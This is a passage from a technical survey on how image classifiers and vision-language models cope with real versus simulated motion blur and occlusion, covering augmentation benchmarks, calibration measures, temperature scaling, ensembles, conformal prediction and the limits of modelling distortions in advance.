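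Simulated blur can differ drastically from real camera motion where the sharp photograph is overexposed. Suppose a street lamp fills one pixel and delivers 20 times as much light as the sensor can record. A sharp photograph stores that pixel as 1, which is pure white. If the camera moves by 20 pixels during the exposure, each pixel along the path receives a twentieth of the light. That is still enough for pure white, so a real photograph shows a bright streak. A program that blurs the sharp photograph spreads the stored 1 over 20 pixels and produces a barely visible streak of 0.05.

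The sharp photograph does not record how bright the lamp was. Rim and colleagues write that the correct values are "impossible to estimate", and use random ones instead. This supports the survey's claim in a narrow sense, because nobody can compute the exact real blur from an ordinary sharp photograph. But the random values noticeably improved the removal of real blur, so training pictures can be useful without being exact.

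Many sensors also read their rows one after another, so the bottom of the picture is exposed later than the top. In the example with the dog, objects 5 metres away move 2 pixels per millisecond. If the sensor takes 20 milliseconds to read all its rows, a lamp post at that distance shifts by 40 pixels between the top and bottom rows and appears to lean. If the camera shakes instead of moving steadily, each row has a different blur kernel.

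### Real blurry photographs

In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues ran the most direct test of simulated blur for classifiers. They searched Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry", collected 1,000 photographs in 100 classes, and compared error rates on these with error rates on the four blurs in ImageNet-C.

The same paper introduced DeepAugment, which passes each training picture through a network built to compress or enlarge images. During this pass, the method randomly alters the network's weights and internal signals, for example by setting some to zero or reversing their sign. The picture comes out distorted but still recognisable.

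| Training of ResNet-50 | Simulated motion blur | Average of four simulated blurs | Real blurry photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61% | 65% | 58.7% |
| First trained on about 14 million labelled pictures | 53% | 59% | 54.8% |
| AugMix | 46% | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 51% | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 39% | 45% | 51.7% |

(All figures are error rates.)

Every method in the table reduced error on both kinds of blur, and the methods ranked in nearly the same order on each. The results therefore support using ImageNet-C to rank methods, but the size of the gains differed too much to support the broader conclusion by Hendrycks and colleagues that it is a good stand-in for real distortions. DeepAugment with AugMix reduced error by 20 points on simulated blur and only 7 on real blur. The larger training set reduced error by 6 points on simulated blur and 4 on real blur,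 so a greater share of its benefit carried over, perhaps because it contained some photographs with real blur.

The test has two weaknesses. "Blurry" includes pictures that are out of focus, so the result is not specific to motion. The photographs also have no sharp versions for comparison, so nobody can tell how many of the errors the blur caused. If some photographs are hard to classify for other reasons, training against blur cannot fix the resulting errors, and the gain on real photographs will look small even if the simulation is good.

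They ran a similar test for occlusion on photographs of clothing, scoring networks on how well they found every item in a picture. Random Erasing raised the score from 41.2 to 42.6 on heavily occluded clothes and by about as much, from 77.6 to 78.9, on test pictures like those used in training. It therefore made the network slightly better overall but gave no extra protection against real occlusion.

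### Adding depth to the simulation

Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, made the simulation itself more realistic. Their motion blur takes distance into account:

1. Take the distance of every pixel from a depth sensor, or estimate it with a neural network, and turn the picture into a cloud of coloured points in space.
2. Choose a path for the camera and compute the view from several positions along it.
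3. Use another network to fill the gaps where surfaces come into view that the original picture did not show.
4. Combine the views into one blurred picture.

In the resulting images, near objects blur more than distant ones. The team set the blur strength so that the images were on average as similar to the originals as those in the flat benchmark, which applies the same blur everywhere. They also created natural occlusion by moving a virtual camera through scanned rooms until, for example, a plant covered part of a fridge.

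Their main task was to estimate which way each surface in a picture faces. They trained a transformer on ordinary pictures, then trained further versions on 2D distortions or on a mix of 2D and 3D ones.

| Training | Error on flat distortions | Error on 3D distortions | Error on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distortions | 6.43 | 6.13 | 24.4 |
| Flat distortions | 5.78 | 5.94 | 23.7 |
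| Flat and 3D distortions | 5.32 | 5.42 | 24.7 |

(The last column measures error on a different scale.)

Training on flat distortions reduced error by 10% on flat distortions but by only 3% on 3D ones. Adding 3D distortions to the training increased the reduction on 3D distortions to 12%. These averages also cover lighting, fog, noise and video compression, so they do not show how much of the gap is due to motion blur.

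Combining DeepAugment with AugMix helped much less on a version of ImageNet with the 3D distortions than on ImageNet-C. This matches the results on real blurry photographs and suggests that a more realistic simulation gives a better estimate of the benefit in practice.

Kar and colleagues did not measure accuracy on real motion-blurred photographs. They showed examples from a camera and from YouTube videos, but they checked realism numerically for focus blur. The model's errors on their simulated focus blur correlated at 0.80 with its errors on pictures from professional effects software, which are also simulated.

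### Where is a moving object?

Motion can smear an object beyond its labelled box, which matters more to an object detector when the object is small. Suppose a dog is 40 pixels wide in a sharp picture and smears by 10 pixels on each side, so that it occupies 60 pixels. The old box covers two thirds of that width, which still counts as correct under the usual rule that two boxes must overlap by at least half. If the dog were only 15 pixels wide, the same smear would widen it to 35 pixels, and the old box would cover 43% of that width and count as wrong.

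Blur kernels in ImageNet-C and similar benchmarks can start at the object's original position and extend to one side, which shifts the object away from its label. Sayed and Brostow centred each kernel so that the bounding box marks the object's average position during the exposure. They also trained some detectors on larger boxes that include every position the object occupied in that time. Neither box gives the object's position at the end of the exposure, which a robot tracking the object may need.

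Their simulated camera paths ranged from jittery to nearly straight. They cut the paths off at five lengths to imitate different exposure times, and trained a standard detector on 10% sharp pictures and 90% pictures blurred with centred kernels. To test the detector on real blur, they used RealBlur, a set of paired photographs, one blurred and one sharp, taken at the same moment by two linked cameras.

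| Test pictures | Original detector | Trained on simulated blur |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated set, sharp | 58.5 | 56.5 |
| Simulated set, shortest blur | 51.0 | 54.9 |
| Simulated set, second shortest | 32.6 | 52.4 |
| Simulated set, medium | 15.8 | 46.9 |
| Simulated set, longest | 4.6 | 31.4 |
| RealBlur, sharp | 42.4 | 40.9 |
| RealBlur, blurred | 29.0 | 35.6 |

(Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.)

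Centring mattered. Training without it gave a score of 40.8 on medium blur, compared with 46.9 with it.

Real blur lowered the original detector's score by 13.4 points, or about a third, and training on simulated blur recovered 6.6 of those points, about half. The loss from real blur was between the losses from the shortest and second-shortest simulated blurs, where training recovered 53% and 77% of the loss, respectively. Training on simulated blur thus worked somewhat less well on real blur of similar strength, but much of the benefit carried over.

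Sayed and Brostow labelled RealBlur, which has no hand-drawn boxes, by running a stronger detector on the sharp photographs and treating its output as correct. The scores therefore measure agreement with that detector.

Deblurring the pictures first carried over to real blur much less well. It raised the original detector's score from 15.8 to 30.3 on simulated blur of medium length, but lowered it slightly on RealBlur, from 29.0 to 28.8. It also lowered the score on the sharp photographs, from 42.4 to 31.5. The deblurring network had been trained on averaged video frames, and it apparently damaged pictures that looked different from those.

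### Recent evidence from deblurring

Most recent comparisons of real and simulated blur evaluate deblurring methods. Many of these methods are trained on GoPro, a dataset of 3,214 pairs of blurred and sharp images in which the blur is simulated by averaging frames from 240-frame-per-second video. *RealVDeblur* (2026) reports that methods trained on such data do notably worse on real blurred video. GoPro's supposedly sharp images also often contain some blur, as *Subtle Motion Blur Detection and Segmentation from Static Image Artworks* (2026) points out, so the network learns from flawed targets.

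Training on real blur does not fully solve the problem. Rim and colleagues found that methods trained on one set of real blurred photographs did badly on another set from a different camera. *iPhoneBlur* (2026), which simulates blur from phone videos, reports that deblurring quality fell by 6.1 to 7.1 decibels on its pictures, which on the usual scale means four to five times the squared error. A change of camera can therefore make deblurring much worse even when both sets contain the same kind of blur.

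*Dynamic Exposure Burst Image Restoration* (2026) reports that a model trained on daytime video with simulated blur and noise gives reliable results on real photographs taken in very low light. It also states that the gap between simulation and reality "cannot be entirely eliminated".

A designer can also train a network on simulated blur and then on real examples. *Image as an IMU* (2025) describes a network trained this way, which uses a single blurred picture to estimate how the camera moved. The real examples were 10,000 blurred pictures from about 30 scenes. Measurements from the recording device's motion sensors provided the correct answers, so nobody had to label the pictures by hand.

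These results probably overstate the difficulty for classifiers. A deblurring method has to restore every pixel, so small errors in the simulated blur leave visible flaws. A classifier can tolerate a less accurate simulation because it only has to distinguish classes, such as dogs and cats.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026 on recognition

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested many models that assign a class to every pixel of a road scene. They checked whether the models that did well on simulated distortions also did well on photographs taken in real bad weather or at night. Averaged over all distortions, the correlation was 0.76.

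For single distortions it varied widely:

| Simulated | Real | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Simulated snow looked different from real snow to people but ranked the models well, and simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. How realistic a simulation looks is therefore a poor guide to its value as a test. The real photographs had no category for motion blur, so the study could not measure how well simulated motion blur predicts performance on the real thing.

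Other recent sets of real photographs also don't test classifiers on motion blur. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes ImageNet-ES, which tests classifiers on photographs taken with a real camera at shutter times from a quarter to a thousandth of a second. But the camera photographed pictures on a monitor, so longer exposures presumably brightened the photographs without adding motion blur. *BOCCHI* (Chen, 2026) presents 633 real photographs from five cameras in which part of the scene is motion-blurred. People marked the blurred regions by hand to test programs that locate blur.

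One recent benchmark measures classification under real motion blur, although the two classes are "photograph" and "AI-generated". In *DINO-Detect*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) collected about 3,500 real motion-blurred photographs and as many images generated from prompts that included motion blur. Their detector, trained on simulated camera shake, was 81.0% accurate. The next best scored 70.8%, and two scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

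The same detector averaged about 88% on blurred copies of pictures from social media, compared with about 96% on the unblurred versions. Its lower score of 81.0% on the new benchmark does not establish that real blur is harder than simulated blur, because the two tests use different pictures. In the new benchmark, every photograph also has blur from a camera, while every generated picture has blur from an image generator. A detector could use that difference as a clue, so the score does not isolate the effect of real blur. Detectors of this kind also rely on very fine texture, which blur removes first, whereas a dog remains recognisable by its shape.

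A cleaner test would give one classifier a sharp photograph of a scene, a real motion-blurred photograph of the same scene and a simulated copy with the same amount of blur. The two-camera system of Rim and colleagues already produces suitable pictures, though they would need class labels. No such test of ordinary image classification seems to exist. For now, the best estimate of how much training on simulated blur helps with real motion comes from Sayed and Brostow's detector, which recovered about half of the loss.

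## What classifiers report about their own confidence

A classifier that misclassifies a blurred picture does less harm if its confidence also drops, because a camera system can then take another picture or pass the decision to a person. Most of the experiments so far measured only accuracy, which does not show whether confidence fell on the pictures the classifier got wrong.

### Calibration and expected calibration error

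A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. Suppose a network classifies 100 sharp pictures with an average confidence of 90%, and 90 of its answers are right. On 100 blurred pictures, its average confidence is 70%, but only 40 answers are right. Its accuracy fell more than its confidence did, which widened the gap between them from 0 to 30 percentage points and left the network overconfident on the blurred pictures.

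The expected calibration error (ECE) measures this gap separately at different levels of confidence. It sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert a_b - c_b\rvert$$

Here $N$ is the number of predictions, $n_b$ the number in bin $b$, $a_b$ the share of those that are right and $c_b$ their average confidence. Suppose the network is 90% confident on half of the blurred pictures and gets 50% of those right, while on the other half it is 50% confident and gets 30% right. The gaps are 40 and 20 points, so the ECE is their average, 0.30. Binning keeps overconfidence in one range from cancelling underconfidence in another, although the result depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

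A network can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* points out that a network that always reports the same confidence can be perfectly calibrated. For example, if it reports 70% for every picture and is right on 70% of them, its ECE is 0. Some studies therefore also measure error detection with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, which is what the network with constant confidence would score.

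The textbook also relates calibration to the division between model and data uncertainty. For common measures of loss $d$, the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[d(\hat p, y)] = \mathbb{E}[d(\hat p, q)] + \mathbb{E}[d(q, y)]$$

where $\hat p$ is the predicted probability, $q$ the true probability given the image and $y$ the actual class. Suppose a blurred picture is equally likely to show either of two breeds, and the network gives one of them 90%. With squared error the expected loss is 0.41. Of this, 0.16 comes from reporting 90% instead of 50%, and 0.25 would remain whatever the network reported. Miscalibration belongs to the 0.16, so it is a form of model uncertainty that a better model could remove.

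### Temperature scaling and deep ensembles

Training encourages overconfidence because a normal label puts all the probability on one class. The training loss keeps falling as the network moves its probability for that class towards 100%.

Temperature scaling corrects this after training. It divides every score by the same number $T$, the temperature, before softmax:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/T)}$$

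At a temperature of 2, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, compared with 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 under ordinary softmax. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Engineers choose the temperature that gives the best probabilities on labelled, normally undistorted pictures held back from training.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. It averages their probabilities, which approximates averaging over plausible weight settings to account for model uncertainty. The networks mostly agree on familiar pictures. On a blurred picture, three of five networks might give "dog" 90%, while the other two give "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%. The ensemble then gives "dog" only 58%, although every network gave its preferred label 90%.

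Temperature scaling cannot adjust to an unfamiliar picture, because the temperature is fixed in advance. For example, suppose a two-class network is 95% confident on sharp pictures but right on only 90% of them. A temperature of 1.34 lowers its confidence to 90%, which matches its accuracy. On badly blurred pictures, the network is 80% confident but right only half of the time. The same temperature lowers its confidence to 74%, so 24 of the 30 percentage points of overconfidence remain.

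### The 2019 comparison

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the first large test of such methods on shifted data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, then tested both on 16 of Hendrycks and Dietterich's distortions, at five severities each.

Besides temperature scaling and ensembles of ten networks, the comparison included dropout, which averages many predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off, and variational inference, which learns a range of values for each weight instead of a single one. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE over all 80 combinations of distortion and severity.

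| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

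Calibration worsened for every method as distortion became more severe, but ensembles were the best calibrated under strong distortion. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve calibration at medium and high severities, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of ten and required five times the computation of a single network.

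In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a summary for general readers that shares its title with the study, Snoek and Nado (2020) write that temperature scaling "often made things worse on shifted data". In the study's overall image results, however, temperature scaling still lowered the ECE compared with no correction, though by less than ensembles did. It raised the median ECE on the online advertising data, from 0.097 to 0.113.

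### Newer networks are often underconfident

Overconfidence was the usual fault in classifiers in 2019. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found underconfidence in three newer networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of undistorted ImageNet pictures correctly but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094 because its confidence was too low. An older vision transformer was less accurate (81.8%) but had an ECE of 0.038.

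When the team added distortions, the ECE of the older networks rose with severity and that of the newer ones fell. Distortion raised confidence relative to accuracy in all the networks. In an underconfident network, this at first brings the two closer together, so the lower ECE does not mean that the newer networks became better at detecting their errors. Suppose a network is right on 86% of sharp pictures with 77% confidence. If blur lowers its accuracy to 70% and its confidence to 68%, the gap shrinks from 9 points to 2 because accuracy fell by 16 points and confidence by only 9.

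The same reasoning explains why a correction fitted on undistorted pictures can make calibration worse on distorted ones. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on undistorted pictures from 0.094 to 0.016 by raising its confidence, which removed the underconfidence that would have offset the effect of a distortion. EVA's ECE was 0.018 higher with temperature scaling than without it at severity 4, and 0.034 higher at severity 5. The warning from Snoek and Nado therefore applies better to EVA than to the networks they tested on images.

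The pattern may not hold outside web photographs. On four sets of biomedical images, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether old or new.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a new hospital scanner or a new location for wildlife cameras. Ensembling again improved calibration, on both shifted and unshifted images. The best results came from ensembles of networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models.

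For a single network, the most effective step was to add a few unrelated images (photographs of textures) to the pictures used to fit the correction, but this often made calibration on unshifted images worse. More complex methods designed for shifted data did not necessarily do better than simple ones. None of the eight tasks isolated occlusion or motion.

A confidence correction fitted only on undistorted pictures can still help under strong distortion. *TrustMix* (2026) introduces one that had the lowest or joint-lowest ECE at severity 5 on distorted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Other methods sometimes beat it on a measure that heavily penalises giving the true class a low probability.

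### Satellite images under cloud and motion blur

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested calibration under simulated cloud, motion blur and sensor noise. They used 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, and trained only a new final layer for each on undistorted satellite and aerial images from four datasets. Eight encoders had been pretrained on satellite and aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs. The other was a simple untrained baseline.

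Cloud acts as an occluder with soft edges. It covered about 20% of the image at severity 1 and all of it at severity 5. The motion kernels were 3 to 21 pixels long, on images 224 pixels wide.

| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Undistorted | 84% |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 66% |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 47% |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 34% |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 15% |

Under cloud, confidence fell much less than accuracy. At severity 3, 15 of the 16 encoders had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.2, compared with three under motion blur. Classifiers can therefore remain overconfident under occlusion. These results do not establish that occlusion is generally worse for calibration than motion, because the severity scales for cloud and blur are not comparable.

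Temperature scaling did not help at cloud severity 3. The ECE rose from 0.400 to 0.403 for the encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. On undistorted images both groups had an average ECE below 0.04, so there was almost no error to learn a correction from.

Ensembles reduced the error at the same severity, but much of it remained. For one encoder, Prithvi, an ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.026 at severity 3 and raised it by 0.027 at severity 5. These ensembles were weaker than those in the 2019 study, where each member was a complete network. Here the five members were only final layers that all received the same features. If cloud made a forest and a lake look alike to the encoder, no member could tell them apart, and all five could make the same confident mistake.

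The team also replaced the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. This roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on undistorted images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the satellite's images contain cloud.

### Conformal prediction under motion blur

Conformal prediction gives several possible classes instead of one class with a confidence value. Its aim is a set that contains the true class at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, applied it to ResNet-152 on ImageNet as follows:

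1. Take 1,000 labelled, undistorted pictures and record the probability that the network gives to the true class of each.
2. Find the threshold that about 90% of these probabilities reach.
3. For a new picture, output every class whose probability reaches that threshold.

If the threshold is 0.15 and a new picture gets 0.60 for dog, 0.20 for wolf and 0.10 for fox, the output is "dog or wolf". This works even if the network is not calibrated, but the new pictures must come from the same distribution as the 1,000.

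The prediction sets contained the true class for 90.1% of undistorted pictures, a rate called coverage, and held 1.8 classes on average. Under the mildest motion blur in ImageNet-C, coverage fell to 87.4% but the average set size stayed at 1.8, so users would have had no sign that the sets had become less reliable. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, coverage fell to 50%.

Other versions of the method allow for a shift by including more classes. One version requires the designer to set two numbers in advance: the share of pictures whose probabilities may change by any amount, and a limit on how much the rest may change. With these set to 2% and 0.002, coverage under mild motion blur rose to 90.7% and the typical set grew to 2.5 classes. Long and colleagues chose the two numbers so that this version would reach 90% at severity 1. The result therefore shows that an adequate allowance exists,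 but does not show that a designer could have guessed it before seeing the shift.

The 90% rate in this version is an average over many choices of the 1,000 pictures. A stricter version aims to reach 90% for nearly every choice. It succeeded at severities 1 and 2 for motion blur, noise and fog, but its typical set held 6.8 classes even under the mildest motion blur. Stronger distortions exceeded the allowance in every version. A larger allowance would help, but it would also enlarge the sets, and a set with hundreds of classes is of little use.

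### Stated and internal confidence in small vision-language models

A vision-language model's confidence can be measured in two ways. The model can write a percentage as part of its answer, and it also computes a probability for each token, or piece of text, it produces. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared these measures in Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. The models had to identify the dish in each of 100 food photographs from four options, under six kinds of distortion.

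Qwen2-VL's stated confidence averaged between 87% and 90% in every condition. The average probability of its answer tokens separated right from wrong answers much better:

| Condition | Accuracy | Error detection, stated confidence | Error detection, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strongest motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Medium low light | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
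| Severe low light | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The first three rows are less certain than they look, because an accuracy of 99% on 100 photographs leaves only one wrong answer, and the motion-blur result depends on about seven. For SmolVLM, token probability was also above chance in all 19 conditions, but some of those results were too uncertain to distinguish from chance. SmolVLM rarely stated a confidence.

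In severe low light, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell by 77 points, but its stated confidence fell by only about 3 and its token probability by about 6.

Temperature scaling fitted on undistorted photographs made this failure worse, raising the ECE in severe low light from 0.650 to 0.756. The reason is probably the same as for EVA. The model was right on 99% of undistorted photographs but reported about 90% confidence. The fitted temperature of 0.5 corrected this by raising a confidence of 90% to about 99%, but it also raised the model's confidence on dark photographs, where that was harmful.

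### Driving models under motion blur and lens occlusion

Larger models have similar problems. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five vision-language models with up to 10 billion parameters. They imitated motion with horizontal kernels 15 to 34 pixels long. For lens occlusion, they heavily blurred two to four elliptical regions in each picture, so the occluder resembles a smear on the lens more than a solid object.

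The table covers 1,117 questions about objects around a car. Each cell gives the result for undistorted pictures, then motion blur, then lens occlusion.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Error detection | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 / 41.5 / 40.9 | 0.67 / 0.62 / 0.65 | 0.50 / 0.52 / 0.51 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 / 34.6 / 36.3 | 0.64 / 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.55 / 0.60 / 0.57 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 / 39.8 / 44.7 | 0.65 / 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.30 / 0.33 / 0.30 |
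| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 / 36.3 / 37.2 | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.24 / 0.23 / 0.23 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 / 44.2 / 43.6 | 0.52 / 0.54 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.21 / 0.20 |

Most of these models' calibration error was already present on undistorted images. Motion blur added at most 5 points, and lens occlusion at most 3.

Error detection declined more consistently. In every model except Alpamayo, motion blur lowered it by 3 to 6 points and lens occlusion by 1 to 5. ECE can be misleading on its own. For example, DriveFusionQA's accuracy rose slightly and its ECE fell slightly under both distortions, but its uncertainty score became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. That score also reflects how much the relevant parts of the picture contributed to the answer, so it differs from the confidence used to calculate the ECE.

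On 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on French driving-theory tests, neither distortion lowered any model's accuracy by more than 2 points. Error detection was close to chance (0.49 to 0.57) even on undistorted pictures. General driving knowledge may be enough to answer many of these questions, in which case blurring the picture would change little.

### Does augmentation improve calibration?

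Augmentation can improve calibration just by raising accuracy. In the example with 100 blurred pictures, training on blur might raise the right answers from 40 to 65. If confidence stays at 70%, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 30 points to 5, but if confidence rises to 95%, the gap is still 30 points. Vasiljevic and colleagues found that training on blur raised both accuracy and certainty, but they did not measure the gap between them.

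Mixup affects confidence more directly because it blends the labels along with the images, so the network trains on probabilities between 0 and 1. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* reports that this improves both calibration and accuracy. Roschewitz and colleagues found a similar benefit on real shifts, where training with slightly softened labels and a penalty on overly certain predictions gave the best calibration before any correction. Cutout and blur augmentation normally keep the full label, so they don't discourage overconfidence in this way.

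The satellite study offers indirect evidence that augmentation improves calibration. Encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than those pretrained on satellite and aerial images in all 15 combinations of distortion and severity. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because training on ordinary photographs usually includes blur and colour changes, while training on satellite images relies mostly on cropping, flipping and masking. The two groups of encoders also differ in design and size, so augmentation may not be the cause.

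In the same study, the satellite encoders' features changed less under distortion than the other group's. Their average similarity to the undistorted features was about 0.82, against 0.61 for the other group. The satellite encoders' confidence also changed less, and they made confident errors more often. Augmentation is meant to produce features that stay the same under distortion. This is useful while the features still identify the class, but it can keep confidence high after they no longer do. Stability does not have to lead to overconfidence, since one encoder, Panopticon, had stable features and was the least overconfident of all.

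Designers can also use augmentation after training, by fitting the correction on randomly altered pictures instead of clean ones. Roschewitz and colleagues note that this works only to the extent that the alterations resemble the shift the classifier encounters in use. Augmentation during training has the same limit.

None of these studies trained the same network with and without blurred or partly erased pictures and compared the two versions' calibration on real motion blur or occluders. The effect of augmentation on calibration is therefore much less certain than its effect on accuracy for the two distortions in the survey's claim.

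### Rejecting images that are too degraded

If a model's confidence were reliably low on the images it could not classify, a system could use that confidence to reject them. Lehmann and colleagues tested this by discarding the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence. This raised accuracy on the remaining predictions for undistorted images, but the gain shrank to zero as the distortions became stronger.

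Part of that decline is arithmetic, because when only 15% of answers are correct, discarding 10% of predictions can raise accuracy to at most 16.7%, even if every discarded prediction is wrong. A second measure, which does not depend on discarding a fixed share, compares the ranking by confidence with a perfect ranking that puts every correct answer above every wrong one. A score of 0 is ideal. The score rose from 0.038 on undistorted images to 0.187 at cloud severity 3 and 0.148 under the strongest motion blur. Confidence therefore became a worse guide to which predictions were wrong, and the larger number of errors was not the only reason.

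A separate check on the image may work better than the classifier's own confidence. Ferdous recommends testing image quality before classification, since neither kind of confidence gave a warning in severe low light. Lehmann and colleagues suggest using the network's internal features, for instance to measure how far an image is from the nearest training images. OASIC already estimates severity from such distances.

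These checks measure how unusual or degraded a picture is, not whether it still shows the class. A limit strict enough for telling two dog breeds apart by their fur would reject many blurred pictures that are clear enough to tell a dog from a lorry. To set a sensible limit, a designer needs labelled examples of the distortion at several severities to measure where accuracy on the actual task becomes too low.

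## Why some distortions cannot be modelled in advance

A designer needs examples of a distortion to set a sensible rejection limit, but Gawlikowski and colleagues doubt that anyone can model every case in advance. Their phrase "difficult if not impossible" covers three problems. The distortion may remove the information that identifies the class. The range of distortions may be too wide to cover in training, even if a program can generate each one. Or nobody may know about the distortion when the designer builds the model.

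### When the information is gone

Suppose two equally common types of van differ only in a badge on the door, and something hides the badge in 40% of the pictures of each type. The best possible classifier gets every picture with a visible badge right and half of the others:

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$$

No training method and no amount of data can raise accuracy above 80%.

Training can still correct the network's confidence. The usual training loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the true class. If the network gives one type 90% whenever the badge is hidden, its average loss on those pictures is 1.20. If it gives both types 50%, the loss falls to its minimum, 0.69. Training on pictures with hidden badges therefore moves the probabilities for those pictures towards 50%. A network that gave its chosen type 100% on every picture would be just as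 accurate, but its expected calibration error would be 0.2.

The 80% limit assumes that the covering is unrelated to the class. Suppose one type of van usually parks behind a fence, so the badge is hidden in 60% of that type's pictures but only 20% of the other's. The badge is still hidden in 40% of pictures overall, but a classifier that guesses the first type whenever it finds no badge is right 90% of the time. Because it relies on where the vans park, its accuracy would fall at a depot without that pattern. A second picture from another angle could also help a classifier exceed the limit, as extra video frames did for objects behind foliage.

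Ortiz distinguishes shifted inputs from inputs with less evidence, and also ran a control for changes in appearance. Heavy JPEG compression, which alters every video frame but leaves the events recognisable, raised the error rate only from 23.6% to 24.2%. Cutting the number of frames from 18 to 6 raised it to 27.4%.

When the number of frames was cut from 18 to 6, the error rate rose by 3.8 points and the average stated confidence fell by 2.8 points, from 0.832 to 0.804. These changes are similar in size, so Ortiz's conclusion that confidence fell far too little seems too strong. With a confidence threshold of 0.71, the system answered 63.7% of the questions with 18 frames and 53.7% with 6, and about 9% of its answers were wrong in both cases. The share of missing frames or pixels is a poor measure of missing evidence, because the rest may be enough to answer. Ortiz's own definition, how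 well the best possible predictor could do with what remains, is a better measure. This is known for the vans but has to be estimated for real pictures, for instance from human accuracy.

### When there are too many combinations

Real pictures often combine distortions, such as motion blur, low contrast and compression in a photograph taken at dusk. The 15 distortions of Hendrycks and Dietterich at five severities give 75 single conditions. The order of a combination also matters, because blurring a noisy picture smooths the noise, while adding noise to a blurred picture leaves the grain sharp. With $k$ different distortions, the number of ordered combinations is

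$$15 \times 14 \times \dots \times (15-k+1) \times 5^k$$

| Distortions in one picture | Ordered combinations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75 |
| 2 | 5,250 |
| 3 | 341,250 |
| 4 | 20,475,000 |

Even these figures treat motion blur of one severity as a single condition, although its direction and path can vary without limit.

The number of combinations does not by itself make training impossible. Many of the orders cannot occur in a camera, where blur forms before the sensor adds noise and compression comes last. Training draws its alterations at random, so 90 passes through ImageNet's 1.2 million or so training pictures would give each of the 341,250 triples more than 300 examples on average. A network may not need even that many, since Mintun and colleagues found that only a small fraction of the training alterations has to resemble a given distortion. The practical issue is whether a network trained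 on some distortions can handle combinations that were not in its training.

In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained networks on clean pictures and on pictures with one of six distortions: low contrast, Gaussian blur, impulse noise, inverted colours, a quarter turn or a swirl. They then tested the networks on 160 ordered combinations of two to six of these distortions. They used pictures of handwritten characters, pictures from the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and pictures of the faces of 388 people.

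After training on single distortions, accuracy was near its ceiling on single distortions, far above chance on pairs, and still fairly good on combinations of three. With five or six distortions, it rarely exceeded chance. Training on single distortions therefore carries over partly to combinations, but less so as more distortions are added.

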